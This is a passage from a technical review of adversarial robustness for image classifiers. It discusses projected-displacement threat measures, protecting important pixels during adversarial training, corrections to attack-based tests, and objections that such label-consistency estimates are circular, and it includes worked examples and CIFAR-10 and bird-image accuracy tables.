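Any ball treats all directions alike, so it excludes harmless changes along with harmful ones of the same size. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, replace the norm with projected displacement, which measures how far a perturbation moves an image towards examples of other classes. They define the threat of a perturbation δ to an image x as

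threat(x, δ) = max over u of max(δ·u, 0) / g(x, u).

Each u is a unit vector pointing from x towards a training image x̃ of another class. δ·u is the distance δ moves in that direction, and movement away from x̃ counts as zero. The scale g(x, u) is half the ℓ2 distance from x to x̃, so a threat of 1 means the perturbation has gone halfway to some image of another class.

Suppose that x lies at (0, 0) on a plane and that the examples of other classes lie at (4, 0) and (0, 10). The scales are 2 and 5. Four perturbations of length 3 then have very different threats:

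| Perturbation | Towards (4, 0) | Towards (0, 10) | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3/2 = 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (2.1, 2.1) | 2.1/2 = 1.05 | 2.1/5 = 0.42 | 1.05 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 3/5 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (−3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A limit of 1 allows (0, 3) and (−3, 0) but excludes the other two. A round ball would have to allow or exclude all four.

One of their ImageNet examples is a photograph of a rose hip. They altered it with Gaussian noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255, and the picture still showed a rose hip. Another change of the same ℓ∞ size turned it into a picture of a different class. For noise, 240/255 is less extreme than it looks, because the ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any pixel value. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, unclipped Gaussian noise typically reaches 240/255 at a σ of about 0.2.

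In a larger test, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 150 combinations of corruption and strength to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They treated all these changes as safe and the difference between two photographs of different classes as unsafe. Projected displacement separated the two groups much better than the ℓ∞ norm did, and about as well as DreamSim, a neural network trained on human judgements to measure how similar two pictures look. But replacing one photograph with another is easier to detect than a small change that makes people see a different class, which is the hard case for the label-consistency assumption.

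Projected displacement would probably miss many changes that alter the label. With the scale at half the distance, a threat below 1 means only that the altered image is still closer in ℓ2 to x than to any of the chosen images of other classes. This is a nearest-neighbour test and has the same weaknesses. For example, Tramèr and colleagues automatically altered MNIST digits by up to 0.4 per pixel. Their program moved each nearly binary pixel about 40% of the way to its value in a nearby digit of another class. That gives a threat of about 0.8, and images further away do not raise it. The measure would therefore accept these changes, although people read 37% of the altered digits as different ones. Muthukumar and colleagues call the factor of one half a heuristic. A smaller factor would exclude more such changes, but choosing it well requires knowing where the label changes.

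The measure can also miss noise that hides the class. For ImageNet, it uses 50 images from each of the other 999 classes. Suppose these are all about 100 away from x, so g is 50. Unclipped noise at σ = 1 moves the image by about 1 along any one direction, and seldom by more than 5 along any of the 49,950 directions towards these images. The threat stays at or below about 0.1 even if the noise has completely hidden a small object.

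Muthukumar and colleagues also used projected displacement to restrict a robustness test. They ran AutoAttack at 16/255 on ImageNet classifiers, then shrank each perturbation until its threat was also at most 16/255. Accuracy rose from 25% to 32% for the best network and from 4% to 17% for another, XCiT-L12. They take this as a sign that the restriction removed unsafe changes. Shrinking the perturbations may also have weakened the attack, because AutoAttack did not search for the worst perturbation within the new limit. They acknowledge that an attack adapted to the limit would often give lower accuracies.

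### Leaving the object untouched

Redgrave and Czajka change the shape of the ball in a simpler way. During adversarial training, they set the perturbation to zero on the pixels that matter most for the class and leave it unchanged elsewhere. The original label then has to be correct only for changes to the less important pixels.

For bird photographs, they used outlines that people had drawn around the birds. For CIFAR-10, they protected the smallest set of pixels that accounted for half of the total size of the gradient of a network they had already trained adversarially. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack, which could change every pixel, including those protected in training. The comparison includes pixel-reweighted training, an earlier method that instead reduces the perturbation on unimportant pixels.

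| Network and training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary adversarial training | 74.39% | 62.14% | 28.40% |
| ResNet-18, unimportant pixels changed less | 79.99% | 70.33% | 34.89% |
| ResNet-18, important pixels protected | 82.34% | 72.40% | 35.10% |
| WideResNet-34, ordinary adversarial training | 83.85% | 75.96% | 45.52% |
| WideResNet-34, unimportant pixels changed less | 78.48% | 68.73% | 33.84% |
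| WideResNet-34, important pixels protected | 86.07% | 75.73% | 36.50% |

Protecting important pixels improved every result for ResNet-18. On the larger network, it raised clean accuracy by about 2 points but lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 by 9 points. Opposite choices of pixels gave almost the same robust accuracy on ResNet-18, so much of that gain may come from weaker perturbations in training rather than better labels. The baseline is also low compared with the 47.35% that Dong and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached at 8/255 with ordinary adversarial training.

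Accuracy on the bird images depended heavily on which pixels were protected. With a ResNet50, human outlines raised clean accuracy from 34.63% to 52.28%, and accuracy at 8/255 from 4.59% to 5.04%. Automatic selection raised clean accuracy to 57.21%, but accuracy at 8/255 fell to 1.64%. The automatic method sometimes protected objects such as a hummingbird feeder, which often appears with hummingbirds but does not determine whether a bird is one.

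### Correcting the test

Bartoldson and colleagues propose changing the test attack so that it produces only images that still fit their original labels. They used the human judgements described earlier to remove invalid images afterwards, but did not build such an attack.

This correction needs no new assumption about distances, but it is hard to turn into a standard benchmark. AutoAttack computes different images for each network, so people would have to judge a new set of images for every entry. Removing invalid images only from the network's errors also favours the network. A fairer method would have people relabel a random sample of all the attacked images, including those counted as correct, and score the network against the new labels, which could lower its accuracy as well as raise it.

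A simpler change is to report results at several radii, as Redgrave and Czajka do. On their WideResNet-34, protecting important pixels does better at 1/255 (81.26% against 80.07%), but ordinary adversarial training does better from 2/255 upwards. Reporting only 8/255 would hide this change in ranking. The original labels should also be more reliable at smaller radii, though reporting those results does not correct the labels at 8/255.

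### Estimating what the classifier is meant to learn

A common objection to these proposals is that they are circular, because anyone who knew the true label of each perturbed image, or the distance to the true boundary, would already have the classifier that training is meant to produce. Similarly, Tramèr and colleagues showed that a perfectly aligned distance measure is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier.

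Dong and colleagues reply that a perfect classifier isn't necessary, because an adversarially trained network's probabilities approximate the true ones and their rule then corrects those estimates. Their formal guarantee is uninformative at the usual radius, as explained earlier, so their evidence is the measured gains. Chowdhury and Urner, like Muthukumar and colleagues, replace the unknown boundary with distances to labelled examples. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that if the true boundary were known, the true labels would never change within a threat of 1, but the proof does not cover the version computed from training images.

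The objection is not decisive, because an imperfect estimate can still be useful. A fixed ball is itself a crude estimate of where the label stays the same, so a replacement only needs to be wrong less often. The more serious problem is that the new estimates can repeat the errors they are meant to correct. Dong and colleagues' teacher learned from kept labels, so it may still label an image a horse when people see a dog. Distances between training images contain no information about altered images that no camera would produce.

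Human judgements avoid this problem but are expensive. The bird outlines show that people can supply them in a cheaper form than a label for every attacked image. People could also check the automatic estimates. For example, they could label images with projected displacement threats just below and just above 1, which would show whether the limit lies near where the class changes.
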